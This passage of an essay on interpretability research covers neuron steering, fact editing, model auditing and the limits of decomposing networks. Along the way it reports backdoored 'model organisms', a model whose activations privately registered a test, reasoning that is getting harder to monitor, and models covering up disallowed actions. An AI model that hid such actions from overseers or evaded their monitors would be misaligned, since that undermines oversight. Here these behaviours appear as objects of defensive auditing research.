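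When labels do exist, neurons still seem to be useful inputs for a detector. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026) compares detectors that read the MLP neurons, residual stream or attention outputs of small vision-language models. Detectors that used MLP neurons beat those that used the residual stream by 1.4 to 2.3 points of AUC, and those that used attention outputs did worst. These detectors fit a formula to a whole set of activations, so their success doesn't show that any single neuron has a clear meaning.

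### Steering with a neuron's output vector

To steer with a neuron, a researcher adds its output vector to the residual stream at a chosen strength c:

new stream = stream + c × w_out

A neuron's activation normally sets the strength of its output, and in most contexts it is close to zero. Steering adds that output at the same strength in every context. If the neuron promotes "John", the model should then produce "John" more often.

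Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, which is impressive for vectors not trained for the purpose. Other untrained vectors have done much worse. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares vectors trained to produce a behaviour with vectors extracted from a model's activations, for example by subtracting the average activations without the behaviour from the average with it. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the trained vectors scored 0.68 and the best extracted ones 0.17, even after a search for the best strength. The two kinds were nearly equal at making a model write in bullet points (0.89 and 0.88), but for speaking French or talking like a pirate, the extracted vectors did no better than no steering.

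The two results are compatible, since the behaviours were different and the extracted vectors weren't the output vectors of single neurons. But they make it hard to say how well untrained vectors steer in general.

Random vectors are a surprisingly hard baseline to beat when steering a model. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. A steering direction built from six questions, which Anthropic had used for a probe that detects backdoored models, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone worried about a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. So a direction that detects a property well may be of little use for changing it.

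### Why successful steering doesn't prove the explanation

The trained vectors that scored 0.68 came with no explanation. Training adjusted them until the model behaved as intended, without anyone needing to know why they worked. Because a vector can steer this well without anyone understanding it, a neuron's success at steering is weak evidence that the researcher has labeled it correctly.

Strong pushes are especially hard to interpret. The makers of the *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 cases, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. The strength of each push was

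c = ± α × r / |w_out|

where r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer and α starts at 1.25. The first push was therefore longer than everything the model had written to the stream so far. The smallpox neuron may well have something to do with disease, but the reply is a poor guide to what it does at its normal strength. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies also changed when the only difference was which other prompts the computer processed in the same batch.

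Steering can also have unpredicted effects alongside the predicted one. Anthropic found that steering learned features that seemed related to gender bias could also significantly affect age bias. An experiment that measured only gender bias would have missed this and made the label "gender bias" look more accurate than it was. The same study found a "neutrality" feature that reduced bias on nine social dimensions with little apparent loss in the model's abilities. However, Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

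A more convincing experiment would steer the neuron only within the range of activations it reaches on ordinary text. The researcher would also write down in advance what should change and what should stay the same, then compare the result with the effect of random vectors of the same length. A wrong label could still pass this test, but it would be much less likely to.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

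In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it. They used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of patching. For a prompt about the city the Space Needle is in, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measures how much of the probability comes back:

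tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

If the probability recovers to 0.5, the effect is 0.499 / 0.922, or 0.54. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues edited the fact with ROME, which changes the output weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They repeated the edits at different layers and scored each one by how much it raised the probability of that answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

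Edits did not generally work better where tracing effects were larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may just reflect the failures in the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

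The residual stream adds up the outputs of the layers, which may help explain the result. Suppose layer 16 gives "Seattle" a lead of 4 over "Rome". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, even if layer 6 played no part in producing "Seattle". The old fact is still there, but the edit outweighs it. Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways are another possible explanation.

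Hase and colleagues also looked for a link between causal tracing results and editing success in four other kinds of edit. The link was strongest for Fact Forcing, which copies the set-up of causal tracing by adding noise to the subject and requiring the edit to restore the right answer. Tracing results predicted success there to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. Localisation seems to predict the results of interventions like the one that produced it much better than the results of other interventions.

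Localisation can still be useful. Causal tracing works with several whole layers at a time and shows where information about the fact is present, which can be some way downstream of the weights that supplied it. Claims about circuits of single neurons are narrower, and these experiments didn't test them. But the experiments do undermine the common argument that a suggested location is right if editing it produces the expected change. Hase and colleagues point out that editing another part of the network might produce the same change. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) takes up the same question.

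A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain the knowledge needed to give it. In later work, Shone and Dunlap tested methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of them appear to hide the knowledge instead.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Auditors need test cases with known answers, so researchers create "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately given a hidden flaw. The researchers can then count how often an auditor finds the flaw with and without a given tool.

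Shone and Dunlap used models with three kinds of flaw: backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to it. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

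They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If fine-tuning mostly changes when these neurons are active and how strongly, descriptions of the original model's neurons should remain useful, so an auditor should not have to describe every neuron again for each new version. However, the method requires access to the weights of both versions.

An audit can also start from whole activation vectors instead of neurons or circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. AI agents given these descriptions beat baseline methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. In an audit of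 Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. An auditor can learn from the descriptions what information is present, but not which neurons or heads put it there. That may be enough if the auditor only needs a lead.

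### From one part to the whole model

Jacob Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work, which raises the question of whether they could get to 100% by explaining one circuit after another.

Nobody knows how many circuits that would take, because each one explains a particular contrast, such as "are" against "is", and there is no complete list of contrasts. Suppose 10,000 circuits of 200 neurons each covered most of what Qwen3-8B does. Counting repeats, they would contain 2 million neurons. The model has only 442,368, so the average neuron would belong to four or five circuits. The true number of circuits could be far higher.

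The count also depends on where one circuit ends and the next begins. The pseudonymous essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that training selects circuits much as evolution selects organisms. It comes to treat defining the circuits' boundaries as the main problem, after first treating it as a detail to fill in later. It tentatively suggests looking for components that training selects together.

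A model can be easier to understand when its tasks share neurons. Llama uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays and ordinary numbers, so one explanation covers all three tasks. But changing shared neurons for one purpose can interfere with another. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness, while those for reasoning are distinct. Setting the shared neurons to the pattern that suits helpfulness made the models less safe, and setting them to the pattern that suits safety made the models less helpful. Separate explanations of the safety and helpfulness circuits could both be correct without mentioning this conflict.

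Good explanations of individual parts may not explain how those parts behave together. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing the name mover heads and their backups together did far more damage than expected from their separate effects.

Imperfect explanations have the further problem that their errors accumulate. Suppose a researcher replaces each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token with a prediction from its description, and each replacement shifts the residual stream by a thousandth of its length. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they grow with the square root of the number of neurons:

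0.001 × √286,000 ≈ 0.53

The total error is then about half the length of the stream. If all the errors point the same way, it is 286 times that length. Both estimates ignore how later layers respond, which could reduce or increase the error. The simulations by Tigges and colleagues replaced one neuron at a time, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq adds that the usual way of reporting this damage hides how serious it is, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Studying a circuit that spans several layers requires several autoencoders at once, which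 could make the predictions even worse. Newer autoencoders may do better, but a low error in one layer doesn't guarantee a low error when several layers are combined.

### Two responses to the size of the task

In the December 2026 statement on priorities, Lindsey gives several reasons why Anthropic's interpretability team moved from full decomposition to nearer-term safety work.

Reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes the need for tools that inspect a model's activations more urgent.

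There is also now more misbehaviour to investigate. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the context drove its decision. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

These are questions about particular events, so a partial explanation can answer them. An investigator asking why a model covered up one action doesn't need to know how it does arithmetic. The new priorities therefore still include circuits research, as one tool among several. A group at Google DeepMind had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven co-authors, including Neel Nanda, announced that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving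 safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks, and wants many AI agents to run experiments on the neurons and circuits. Labour would then matter much less than in 2020, when people spent months on one family of curve detectors.

The *Neuron Persona Library* shows that labelling on this scale is already practical. It collected almost 1.9 million replies from Qwen3-8B and used Claude Haiku 5.5 to sort and label them. But no human has checked the labels, and all the replies are to the same three-word question. When the library reran 580 of the clearest personas in three different batch layouts, 536 reproduced. That is a good rate for clear cases, but it measures whether the model gives a similar reply again. A neuron can reliably produce similar replies to this question even if its label is wrong for ordinary text.

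Better-tested descriptions, like those written by Tigges and colleagues' agents, take more work per neuron and still don't explain the connections between neurons. Researchers also still disagree about whether the labels are accurate enough to build on. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure next in a separate labelling study.
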